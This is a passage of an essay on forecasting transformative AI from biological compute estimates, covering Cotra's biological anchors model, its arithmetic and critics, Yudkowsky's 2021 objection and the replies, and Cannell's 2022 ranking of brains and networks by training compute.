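For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain's running compute and a horizon of one to 32 years but reduced the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. Evolution selected among compact genomes that each describe how to grow a large brain, a much smaller search than one through all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon build a network this way. She took the anchor more seriously as a guess at how much of an ordinary network's training must involve long tasks.

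Cotra also had some evidence against the idea that the genome sets the number of data points needed for training. A model about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain might be enough to learn new video games as quickly as people do, but nobody had trained a model to do this. That is unsurprising if the neural-network formula is right, because training would cost about $200 million. If the genome set the number of data points, training would cost only a few million dollars, which several laboratories could easily have paid.

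The evolution anchor counts the computation in all the nervous systems that have ever led up to humans. Cotra assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with a nervous system like that of a tiny worm, running at 10^4 FLOP/s. Neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, so the total is

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

This estimate omits the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions that omission. Even so, the estimate probably overstates the computation engineers need. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play the video game StarCraft with about 10^23 FLOP, which by this count is about as much as evolution used in a hundredth of a second.

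| Anchor | How Cotra calculated it | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | brain's FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds × 1,000 | 10^27, later adjusted to 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | F × H × K × P^α, with H around 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | same formula, with P = 7.5 × 10^8 and H of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | same formula, with H around nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
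| Long horizon | same formula, with H around a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | animals alive × FLOP/s of each × seconds | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | none | none | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgments. She regarded the long horizon as a cautious default and gave about an 80 percent chance that it or something requiring less compute would work, though she added that somebody could reasonably say a third. All the estimates assume the algorithms of 2020 and a few years of engineering.

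### From FLOP to a date

To turn these figures into dates, Cotra needed to estimate how much compute a developer could buy in each future year, which depends on the price of computing and the largest budget. She also needed the rate of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) sets out the values she chose.

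In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. It had recently taken three or four years to halve, but she expected new chips to bring back the earlier, faster pace.

Cotra extended the recent trend in spending on the largest training runs from about $1 million for AlphaStar to $1 billion in 2025. She assumed spending would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the leading country's gross domestic product (GDP). By comparison, the Manhattan Project took about half a percent of US GDP.

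Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had found that the compute needed to reach the same accuracy in that field fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time of two to three years, because progress is easier in a field that researchers already understand well.

The table below is a simplified version of her calculation. It assumes that better algorithms halve the compute needed for training every three years, a tenfold reduction each decade, and that 1 percent of American GDP is $200 billion today and grows by 3 percent a year. The last column shows effective compute, the amount of compute that would give the same result with 2020 algorithms.

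| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP bought | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 3 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^32 |
| 2052 | $500 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^32 | 6 × 10^35 |

On these numbers, the largest training run passes the middle of the short-horizon estimate before 2040 and the middle of the medium-horizon estimate in the mid-2040s. By 2052 it still has not reached the long-horizon or evolution estimates. Each estimate covers a wide range, so even if it is the right one, a training run that passes its middle has only about an even chance of success.

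Cotra's full model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. It could not have gone above 90 percent, because she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it needed more compute than evolution had used. Compute later grew faster than she had assumed, as John Crox found in a 2025 review that Alexander (2026) discusses in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

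### The dispute over the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the closest of the six to Moravec's method. It requires only the brain's running compute and how long a person takes to grow up, with no estimate of parameters or horizons. At 2020 prices, a brain's lifetime compute of 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million.

Cotra did not think 10^24 FLOP would be enough, even if the lifetime anchor was the right one. Existing systems needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 had trained on about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. A model less efficient than the brain would also need more training data as well as more compute to run, because a network that uses ten times as much compute usually has about ten times as many parameters to train. And babies may be born with some knowledge of faces, language and physical objects that a machine would have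 to learn. Cotra therefore multiplied the lifetime figure by 1,000, a number she called somewhat arbitrary, and allowed for a long tail of higher values.

Cotra still gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent, mainly for economic reasons. If the anchor were right, there was a substantial chance that a company could already have trained a transformative model with less compute than AlphaStar used, and a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough. Many companies could afford that, but none had produced such a model. Cotra used this evidence to adjust all her anchors, ruling out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and making those between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP less likely. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its central estimate to 10^28 FLOP.

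The lifetime figure also conflicts with what Cotra knew about neural networks. A network with 10^15 parameters would need far more training than the figure allows, even with feedback every second. To stay within that limit, a transformative model would have to be thousands of times smaller than she expected and learn from very short tasks, or else learn from much less data than any known network of its size.

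Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought these reasons depended on the kind of algorithm. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he supposed, without fully believing it, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that is very different from deep learning, that people could understand, and that nobody had discovered yet. If so, the amount of data that deep networks need is no guide to what the brain's algorithm would need, and the economic argument also fails, because companies cannot train a model with an algorithm that nobody knows.

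Byrnes also objected to the factor of 1,000, because Carlsmith's conversion of the brain's activity into computer operations already includes much of the machine's disadvantage. By Byrnes's rough figures, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s draws about 200 kilowatts, compared with 20 watts for a brain, so it is already 10,000 times less efficient. Another factor of 1,000, added because machines are generally worse than nature, would count the same disadvantage twice.

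He thought the factor should be well below one once engineers had worked with the algorithm for a few years. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in nanoseconds, but simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator to get the same answer would take it far longer. Similarly, some circuits of about 30 neurons produce a simple repeating rhythm that a programmer could write as a sine wave in one line of code.

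Byrnes estimated a more than 25 percent chance that researchers could train transformative AI for less than $10 million within ten years of understanding the algorithm. He noted that deep learning took seven years to get from AlexNet to GPT-2, and guessed that a new method would need three to six because the chips, money and trained people already existed.

Byrnes's objection to double counting is strong if researchers have found the brain's algorithm. But Carlsmith's figure is for a machine with the right software, and Cotra's factor of 1,000 was partly meant to allow for not having it. Byrnes and Cotra disagree mainly about which algorithm people will use. Byrnes acknowledged that Cotra had deliberately left out breakthroughs of the kind he imagined.

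Byrnes's version also loses most of the lifetime anchor's usefulness for forecasting, because it estimates how much computing power training would take after the discovery but not when the discovery will happen. If he is right, the hardware has been affordable for some time and the date depends on an insight, which is close to what McCarthy told Moravec in 1976. His argument is a good reason to give more than 5 percent weight to the possibility that training takes little computing power, but it does not show that transformative AI is near.

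### Early criticism of the model

David Roodman reviewed an early version of the report in April 2020. His main criticism, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach to the anchors. Cotra treated them as rival hypotheses and combined them in a weighted mixture, so the combined range is nearly as wide as the gap between the lowest and highest anchors. One could instead treat them as rough measurements of the same quantity and average them, which would give a much narrower range.

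The choice of averaging method barely affects the central estimate. Averaging the exponents with Cotra's weights gives between 10^34 and 10^35 FLOP, about the same as the medium-horizon estimate. Her approach seems better because the anchors make incompatible assumptions about how training works. If the lifetime anchor is right, the evolution figure is almost irrelevant to the compute needed.

The blogger Nostalgebraist criticised the model's dependence on Moore's law. The criticism applies much more to the later dates than to the early ones. Under Cotra's assumptions, the largest budget grows about 8,000-fold between 2020 and 2031, from $1 million to $8 billion, while computing becomes only about 20 times cheaper. Budgets reach their limit of 1 percent of GDP in the early 2040s, after which almost all growth has to come from better chips and algorithms. Cotra assumed that chips would improve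 until the late 2070s, when a dollar would buy 10^24 FLOP, ten million times as much as in 2020.

If chips had stopped getting cheaper in 2025, a budget of $500 billion in 2052 would buy 2 × 10^29 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^32. Algorithmic progress would make that equivalent to about 3 × 10^32 FLOP, enough to pass the middle of the short-horizon estimate but not the genome or medium-horizon ones. The 2052 median therefore depends on chips getting cheaper for about three decades, while the 10 percent chance by 2031 depends mostly on how much companies are willing to spend.

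Marius Hobbhahn, another AI safety researcher, objected that Cotra used single values where she should have used ranges. Her compute requirements were distributions, but she assumed, for example, a single halving time for the price of computing. Over the 27 years from 2025 to 2052, computing becomes about 11,600 times cheaper if its price halves every two years, but only 512 times cheaper if it halves every three. Cotra also published a conservative and an aggressive set of inputs, which helps, but each set also uses fixed values. A model with ranges would give more probability to very early and very late dates.

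That change alone would not necessarily make the median earlier. Hobbhahn modified Cotra's code and got shorter timelines. In an update to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he moved his median for artificial general intelligence to 2030 or earlier, though he remained unsure how much weight to give the whole approach.

Alexander tried changing several inputs at once. He gave more weight to the lifetime anchor and none to the genome, limited spending to 0.1 percent of GDP, lowered economic growth to 2 percent and had chip prices halve every 3.5 years. He also assumed faster algorithmic progress, with the computing power needed halving every 1.5 years. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the faster algorithmic progress offset much of the effect of smaller budgets and slower declines in chip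 prices.

Some forecasters valued the framework more than Cotra's numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo thought her compute requirements were too high, but he called the report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines and compared it to a climate model. He argued that even people who thought data would be the main obstacle could use it, by raising the compute requirement and replacing the rate of algorithmic progress with a rate of progress in collecting data. This flexibility helps forecasters find where they disagree. It also makes the framework itself much harder for events to refute than a particular set of inputs, such as those behind the 2052 forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the framework itself in December 2021, because he thought biology was the wrong place to look for inputs.

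## Yudkowsky's 2021 objection and the replies to it

Yudkowsky had made forecasts of this kind himself. In 1999, at nineteen, he named 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself. By December 2021 he thought the approach was mistaken. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", is written as a series of conversations between him and Moravec, Kurzweil, an unnamed person who had estimated evolution's total computation, and Open Philanthropy. He invented most of what the others say, so the post is good evidence only of his own views.

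### The energy analogy

Yudkowsky argued that machines will use computation very differently from brains. If matching the brain's consumption of a resource were a sound basis for forecasting when AI will arrive, it should work for energy as well as for computation. It fails for energy, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts and engineers have long been able to supply a computer with that much power. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything, because neurons use it to pump ions across their membranes and chips use it to switch transistors.

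One could answer that computation is more closely related to thinking than energy is. Yudkowsky thought the comparison based on computation looks better only because people know less about it. He argued that nobody knows how the brain uses its computation or how the first human-level machines will use theirs, and "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He expected the details to reveal differences as large as those for energy, so he thought forecasters should discount the comparison in advance.

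One such difference is speed. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so neuroscientists estimate that a brain takes at most about 100 sequential steps to recognise something at a glance. A processor can perform a billion sequential steps a second. It can do 1,000 simultaneous operations one after another, but 1,000 slow processors often cannot split 1,000 sequential steps among themselves, because each step may need the result of the one before. A good enough programmer should therefore be able to build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain.

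Yudkowsky also pointed out that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics allows for its computation. Evolution has had far longer to improve neurons than to improve general intelligence, so he expected the brain's algorithms to be wasteful too. This is weaker evidence, because inefficient cells could still run an efficient algorithm.

Both points are good reasons to doubt that a machine needs as much running compute as the brain to match its abilities, but they are about what is possible in principle and do not indicate when anyone will write the better program. Yudkowsky concluded that the right answer in 1999, when he made his own forecast, would have been "I don't know".

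### A target that moves

In Yudkowsky's account, human-level AI arrives when the rising supply of computing power meets the amount AI requires, which falls as researchers learn more. Forecasters have good graphs of the supply, but not of how much researchers know or how much computing power AI requires at a given level of knowledge. An estimate of the brain's computing power does not give that requirement at any particular time.

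He illustrated this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose somebody guesses that destroying the world now takes an IQ of 200 and that the smartest people have an IQ of 190. The ten-point gap would then close in 15 years. Even if the law were exactly true, the date would be worthless, because the figure of 200 is made up.

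The usual defence is that large errors in a compute target move the date very little. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec says that an error of three orders of magnitude shifts it by only ten years. That is reasonable if the error can't be larger, but candidate figures for training compute range from 10^24 FLOP, a brain's lifetime total, to 10^41, Cotra's evolution figure. That gap is 56 doublings, which would take 28 years if compute doubles every six months and 113 years if it doubles every two years.

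Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Yudkowsky objected that researchers switch to methods that use compute in other ways, rather than only making the same method more efficient. He estimated that Cotra's rate implies about a 50-fold gain in efficiency between 2006 and 2021. If so, the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI of 2021 with 50 times its compute, and to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

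Neither seems plausible, because in 2006 researchers could barely train networks with more than a few layers and had trouble using extra compute. In 2007 the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because nobody had a standard way to get better results from a single large model.

Cotra answered in the comments that her definition allows for some invention. She asks what a large team of good researchers could achieve from a given year's knowledge, with an enormous budget and two to five years. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years early with significantly more compute, and GPT a couple of years early with somewhat more. Allowing for invention makes the assumption more believable but much harder to check, because nobody can observe what a hypothetical team would have invented.

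### From evolution's total towards one brain

For people who insisted on using biology, Yudkowsky suggested treating evolution and a single brain as two anchors, with the true requirement moving from the first toward the second. In 1960 researchers knew so little that, even with an unlimited computer, their quickest way to general intelligence might have been to rerun evolution, which he put at about 10^43 operations. Gradient descent, the procedure of small repeated corrections that trains neural networks, searches far more efficiently. He estimated that it had already lowered the requirement by ten orders of magnitude, to about 10^33, and expected further discoveries to bring it closer to the amount of computation a single brain uses.

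Yudkowsky described the lower anchor as the computing power needed to run one brain, which is a rate, while the figure for evolution is a total. The total compute a brain uses over a lifetime, 10^24 FLOP, is a better match. With that as the lower anchor, the estimate for 2020 methods falls about halfway between the two anchors in orders of magnitude.

The compute needed for AI could also fall below that of a single brain. For the limit, Yudkowsky preferred to imagine a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. By Moravec's figures, personal computers were still about a million times too weak to match a brain in 1999.

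Kokotajlo objected that Cotra's report already covers this range, since it includes both a lifetime and an evolution anchor and puts most of the probability between them. That is true, and the rates of decline are also similar. A fall of ten orders of magnitude over the 60 years from 1960 is a halving of the computing requirement every 1.8 years, slightly faster than Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky attributed the fall to changes of method that nobody could have dated beforehand. He thought the two anchors were useful for seeing which way the requirement was moving, and advised against using them to calculate a date.

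### Karnofsky's defence of the estimate as an upper limit

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy responded later that month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He mainly argued that Cotra had estimated when training a brain-sized network would become affordable, without assuming that AI would be built that way. If somebody finds a cheaper route first, AI comes sooner, so her estimate is a rough upper limit. He had already made this case in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method's details.

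An upper limit of this kind holds only if the expensive method works. Yudkowsky suspected it would not, and that a brain-sized GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to GPT, with decades of further development, probably would work. He noted that deep learning had been the main source of breakthroughs for nearly a decade. Later evidence has favoured Karnofsky on this point. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by February 2026 the gains from scaling had mostly continued as predicted and no new paradigm had replaced deep learning.

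Yudkowsky's position also had some tension in it. If a brain-sized network might never work, Cotra's date could be too early, yet he also called it predictably too late. He admitted this in the post and separated two claims, that brain-based estimates are very weak evidence about the date, and that he expected AI sooner than Cotra did for other reasons.

Karnofsky's position has a similar problem, because neither he nor Cotra really used the estimate as an upper limit. Cotra treated her result as a rough central estimate, and Karnofsky's median was around 2060, later than hers. The model leaves out obstacles such as a shortage of suitable data, and both also pushed their dates later out of general caution about dramatic claims. Their final dates therefore depend on judgments that are not in the model.

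Karnofsky's argument about evolution is stronger. He argued that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, so evolution's total must be relevant even if it is a poor median. The total does seem to be an upper bound, provided it includes everything that mattered, but it is so high that it rules out very little. On the simplified version of Cotra's assumptions, effective compute in 2052 is more than five orders of magnitude below even her lower figure for evolution.

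### The 30-year pattern

In the 1980s Charles Platt observed that forecasts of human-level AI always seem to put it 30 years away. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge cited him in a 1993 talk for NASA that predicted superhuman intelligence within 30 years. Yudkowsky noticed that Cotra's median was also about 30 years away. He suspected that 30 years is what sounds reasonable to forecasters, and that a model with enough adjustable inputs will tend to produce it.

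The main forecasts discussed so far fit the pattern only on average:

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1974 | about 1984 | 10 |
| Moravec | 1988 | 2028, on one reading | 40 |
| Vinge | 1993 | by 2023 | 30 |
| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 | 41 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | 24 |
| Legg | 2009 | 2028 | 19 |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2052 | 32 |

The average is 28 years, but the range is 10 to 41. If the law were strictly true, each forecaster's date would also move later as time passed. Moravec moved his 12 years later between 1988 and 1999, but Kurzweil and Legg kept theirs, and by 2022 Cotra had moved hers earlier, to 2040.

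Larger samples give similar results. Matthew Barnett plotted many past forecasts, collected by AI Impacts, against Platt's line and thought they supported it fairly well for a law that was half a joke. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that a proper trend line would put a 2020 forecast more than 30 years out. A commenter fitted the line and found that it did. Leaving out forecasts of dates after 2100 brought the line closer to Platt's, with a median of 25 years, but the commenter admitted that the cut-off was arbitrary.

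Karnofsky added that his own median was 40 years away, while other readers of the same report had settled on 15 or less. This shows that readers do not have to conclude 30 years from the report, but it also partly supports Yudkowsky's complaint about adjustable inputs, because they could evidently use it to reach very different dates.

Even if forecasters always predicted that AI was 30 years away, a particular 30-year forecast could still be correct. The pattern is a reason to check the inputs that the author chose by judgment. In Cotra's case the most important was algorithmic progress, for which she chose a slower rate than OpenAI had measured.

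Yudkowsky also rejected the idea that people who are unsure should move their dates towards 2050. A forecaster can be vague about the year and still make a very confident claim. A forecast with a median date for AI 50,000 years away is extremely spread out, but it gives AI only about a 1 percent chance of arriving in the next thousand years.

### Shulman on hardware, and the chess experiment

Shulman defended the focus on computing power in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Progress in AI depends on compute, research labour and time. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few, so he thought compute explained more of the progress and deserved more of a forecaster's attention. He later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that research labour in the chip industry had grown 18-fold while computing performance grew a million-fold. These figures describe chipmaking rather than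 AI research.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, objected that knowledge accumulates even when the number of researchers stays the same. If a hundred people work on a problem for twenty years, labour has not grown, but the field has gained twenty years of discoveries. Slow growth in labour therefore does not show that better software contributed little. Shulman agreed that growth figures alone could not settle how much software contributed if compute and labour rise together. He pointed to experiments that separate their effects by running old and new software on old and new machines.

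Christiano had proposed one of these in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He started with Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, on the hardware it used at the time. Hippke had already tested modern chess programs on old computers, and at Christiano's request he tried the reverse, which he describes in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 as the modern program because later versions use a neural network trained in advance, and he wanted to count only the compute used during play.

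One could have won the 1995 championship while spending about 50 times less on compute with modern software, or well over 1,000 times less with modern hardware. These savings equal 5.6 doublings from software and at least 10 from hardware, so hardware contributed more, as Shulman had said.

The answer is the opposite for the playing strength that programs had reached by 2015. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, and the number of positions multiplies with every extra move, so each doubling of compute adds only a little strength. Christiano concluded that old programs basically cannot reach modern strength, however much compute they get. The factor saved by software is the compute the old program would need divided by the compute the new one needs. For the 2015 target, the old program would need an enormous or infinite amount, so software gets nearly all the credit.

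Hardware may still have mattered. Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that every algorithm works well only over a limited range of compute, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range. Shulman similarly thought that much software progress consists of learning to use bigger machines. On this view, programmers write better programs when faster computers make them worthwhile. This is not the whole explanation, because modern software also does better on the old computers.

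Only the 2015 question resembles an AI forecast, because Cotra asked how much compute the methods of 2020 would need for something no machine could yet do. Someone who asked in 1995 how big a computer Fritz would need to play as well as a 2015 program would have got an absurd answer and a date far too late. Christiano's data are therefore some of the best evidence in the discussion for Yudkowsky's moving-target argument.

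The evidence from image recognition favours hardware less, even for an old target. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* quotes OpenAI's comparison of a 44-fold gain from better algorithms with the 11-fold cost reduction that Moore's law would have brought over the same period. However, cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in training compute since AlexNet. Shulman's claim is therefore much stronger for the compute developers used than for chip prices.

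### Christiano's demand for a better method

Christiano said he had only skimmed the post, but he objected to its title. He argued that anyone who claims a forecasting method has never worked should compare it with another method, and he thought forecasts based on the brain had done relatively well. Oliver Habryka replied that one can show that a method is bad without having a complete replacement. Christiano accepted this but still wanted evidence about whether the method had worked in the past.

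Karnofsky did compare Moravec's forecast with an alternative, which was most people's assumption that human-level AI is nowhere near and not worth thinking about. That is a low standard, because those people never considered the question. He read Moravec as predicting human-level AI between 2010 and 2020, which is a disputed reading, and thought the forecast would look extremely good if it arrived between 2025 and 2040. He found the forecast impressive even if the true date was 2060, his own median, although Moravec would then have been wrong by at least 40 years.

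In 2021 the method's record was too thin to support either side. Moravec's early dates of 1984 and 2000 had proved wrong, and most of the later ones were still in the future. Nobody had published a dated forecast based on the brain for image recognition or language models, so the method was untested there. Two or three failures are too few to show that the method never works, and Christiano did not name any successes.

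Yudkowsky instead advised expecting no more than about two years' warning and planning accordingly. This advice gives no date to compare with Moravec's. Yudkowsky declined to name a median year, though he acknowledged that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. Christiano thought Moravec's views looked more reasonable in hindsight than those Yudkowsky held ten years later.

Yudkowsky proposed a useful test: a model good enough to predict AI milestones decades ahead should also make bold predictions about the next few years. Cotra's model makes such predictions about budgets and chip prices, but not about what AI systems will be able to do. Researchers who extrapolated from their own experiments, such as Kaplan's team, best met his standard, but they were answering a much narrower question.

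### Whether the conversion can be measured

Karnofsky also answered the energy analogy by describing a world in which he would take a forecast based on watts seriously. In that world, AI would improve steadily as machines used more power for computation, and that power would be approaching the brain's just as AI began to succeed at vision and speech. Machines would also have shown insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption, and no better measure than watts would be available. He thought computation was a better measure.

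Computation clearly meets the first condition, since Kaplan's team had measured how language models improve with more of it. The comparison with insects is less convincing. Yudkowsky remarked that if engineers could easily use as much computation as evolution had, supercomputers should already have been better at matching a spider's vision and agility.

The forecast from 20 watts fails for two reasons. It assumes that a machine needs as many watts as a brain, but by Byrnes's rough figures, a computer with the brain's running compute draws about 10,000 times as much. Even with the right conversion, it would give the wrong date, because electricity was not what held earlier AI researchers back. Forecasts based on the brain's computing power share the first problem but not obviously the second, because a shortage of compute did hold back neural networks for years.

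The analogy therefore refutes forecasts that simply assume a machine needs as much compute as a brain, but not forecasts based on measuring how much machine compute replaces a given amount of brain compute. Moravec had measured this for one small piece of tissue, the retina. Cotra's conversion factors, ten for running compute and 1,000 for lifetime compute, were closer to educated guesses.

Measuring the conversion rate between brain compute and machine compute once would not be enough, because the rate changes as algorithms improve and may differ greatly between tasks. Machines do arithmetic with a tiny fraction of a brain's compute, but moving around like an animal has been much harder for them. A forecaster also has to assume that the rate for an ability no machine has yet will be about the same as the rate for abilities machines already have.

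How much this matters depends on how widely the rates vary. If they stay within a factor of 100 for the abilities of interest, the error is 6.6 doublings, or about three years when compute doubles every six months. If they vary by ten orders of magnitude, the error is 33 doublings, which is nearly 17 years at that pace and 66 years at the older pace of one doubling every two years. Yudkowsky expected the differences to be enormous, but neither he nor those who replied in 2021 measured them.

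## Cannell's 2022 ranking of brains and neural networks by training compute

In 2022 Jacob Cannell proposed a model in which the conversion rate between brain compute and machine compute hardly varies. He expected a brain and a neural network that had used the same total compute for learning to be about equally capable, as long as both learn efficiently. He ranked 17 brains, brain regions and networks by training compute and gave a 75 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032.

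### Compute per step times number of steps

The model is one line:

**P = C × T**

C is the compute a system uses in one step of learning, and T is the number of steps. For a network, P is the training compute; for an animal, P is the lifetime compute up to maturity. Cannell claimed that the abilities of the best systems rise in proportion to P if they have a flexible design, an efficient way of learning, and a memory that roughly matches the amount of data they learn from.

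A honey bee has about a billion synapses. Cannell allowed each of them 100 operations a second, and he assumed that a bee matures in about ten days, or 10^6 seconds. This gives

10^9 synapses × 100 operations per second × 10^6 seconds = 10^17 operations.

AlexNet took 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so it ranks slightly above the bee. Cannell took most of his figures for networks from Sevilla and colleagues. These are the main entries in his table:

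| System | Compute spent on learning | Cannell's description |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 10^11 | roundworm |
| Swiss digit reader | 10^14 | digit classifier |
| DeepMind's Atari player | 4 × 10^15 | Atari games |
| Honey bee | 10^17 | general robot |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 | image classifier |
| Lizard | 10^19 | general robot |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 | professional-level Go |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | ambush, play, curiosity |
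| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | tools, plans, self-recognition |
| VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft player | 5 × 10^22 | Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | many language tasks |
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 | many language tasks |
| Human | 10^25 | general intelligence |
| Ethereum mining | 5 × 10^28 | entropy |

The last row is the computing used to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, between 2018 and September 2022. Cannell estimated that it equalled about three million graphics cards running for five years, or by his count the computing a brain does in 5,000 human lifetimes. It produced no intelligence because it met neither of the two conditions: there was no network to train and no data to learn from.

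The animal figures depend heavily on the rate of 100 operations a second per synapse. Cannell called this roughly the maximum and put the average at about one spike a second. He used the higher figure because the brain computes only where a spike arrives, while a typical network computes every connection at every step. He guessed that the human brain's 10^14 operations a second are equivalent to 10^16 in a network.

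Without that factor of 100, the animals keep their order but fall relative to the machines. The bee drops to 10^15, below the Atari player, and the human drops to 10^23, below GPT-3. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain gives 10^24 over thirty years, which is between Cannell's figures for a human with and without the factor. The claim that a given network matches a given animal therefore depends partly on a guess about how much a sparse operation is worth.

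### From the ranking to dates

Cannell estimated when AI would reach each animal's level by extending the trends that Sevilla and colleagues had measured, with some allowance for slower progress in chips. By this method, AI becomes about as capable as a roundworm in the mid-1990s, a honey bee between 2012 and 2016, a raven between 2016 and 2024, and a human between 2026 and 2032.

The last window is later than extrapolation would give. In the fits by Sevilla and colleagues, training compute for the largest models reaches 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022 and doubles every 9.9 months, while compute for the rest reaches 2 × 10^22 FLOP and doubles every 5.6 months. If both trends had continued, the largest models would have passed 10^25 FLOP around the start of 2025 and the others about a year later.

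Part of the difference comes from the slowdown Cannell expected. The rest comes from his view that a shortage of compute gradually stops being a constraint around parity, which here means training compute equal to a brain's lifetime compute. In his view, a project far below parity has almost no chance of producing AGI. The chance rises as a project's compute passes the brain's, and a project with several orders of magnitude more is unlikely to fail for lack of compute. He placed most of his probability for AGI's arrival between the time when the first projects approach parity and the time when most large projects have passed it.

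He expected most of the early projects to fail. In the comments he wrote that many models would have far more compute than a brain but nobody would call them AGI, because general intelligence also needs a suitable design, training environment and objective. Each project has only a small chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds grows with the number of projects. For example, if each had a 5 percent chance and their results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 40 percent with ten projects and 79 percent with thirty.

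Real projects are not independent, because laboratories copy one another's methods. If they all lack the same idea, thirty attempts are not much more likely to succeed than one. Cannell accepted that AGI might need new algorithms but thought they would come quickly once researchers could afford the hardware to test them. He wrote, "Ideas are cheap, hardware is not," and compared AI research to writing software when every full compilation takes months. Moravec had made much the same argument against McCarthy.

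Cannell's view of parity makes his forecast hard to refute early, because he expected models to pass 10^25 FLOP and still fall short of human intelligence. The forecast would look wrong only if many varied projects had gone well past parity for some years without achieving AGI, or if AGI arrived with far less compute than a brain uses.

Cannell considered three ways the trend could fail. The first was that chips might stop improving. He answered that they were already nearly good enough, because Nvidia's forthcoming H100 could perform 10^25 operations in under 1,000 chip-years, for a few tens of millions of dollars. At the chip's peak speed of 3.6 × 10^15 operations a second, this would take about 90 chip-years, so his figure allows for chips running well below peak speed. The second was that companies might prefer narrow systems because general ones carry legal and political risks. He thought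 this could delay AGI by years but not decades, since AGI would eventually become too cheap to prevent. The third was that the human brain might have some special feature that more compute cannot supply.

### Whether the human brain is special

Cannell argued that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger and trained for longer. He had already argued in 2015 that the brain is a general learning machine. Only humans have complex technology and culture, but he rejected the inference that evolution may have found something new in the human brain.

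He had three main reasons. The major parts of the human brain also exist in other mammals and do similar jobs, and most vertebrates share the same general layout. The early human lineage emerged in about a million years, or 100,000 generations, which he thought was long enough to adjust the sizes of existing parts but too short to develop a major new one. He also expected that neuroscientists would have found any important new structure by 2022. The last reason is the weakest, because neuroscientists still disagree about how the brain learns and might not recognise such a structure if they saw it.

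Cannell compared culture to a nuclear chain reaction to explain why a fairly modest difference in brains led to such a large difference in achievements. Other animals learn almost entirely from their own experience. Once early humans could pass on what they had learned reliably enough, each generation started with more knowledge than the last, which favoured still larger brains and longer childhoods. He estimated that one person takes in about 10^16 bits by the age of thirty, while civilisation has taken in about 10^27 bits, which an educated person receives in highly compressed form.

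Elephants and whales are an obvious problem for this account, because some have very large brains and long lives. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. Cannell replied that most of these neurons are in the cerebellum, where a typical neuron has only a handful of synapses, and that an elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as a human's. The elephant probably has fewer synapses overall than a person, so its P should be lower.

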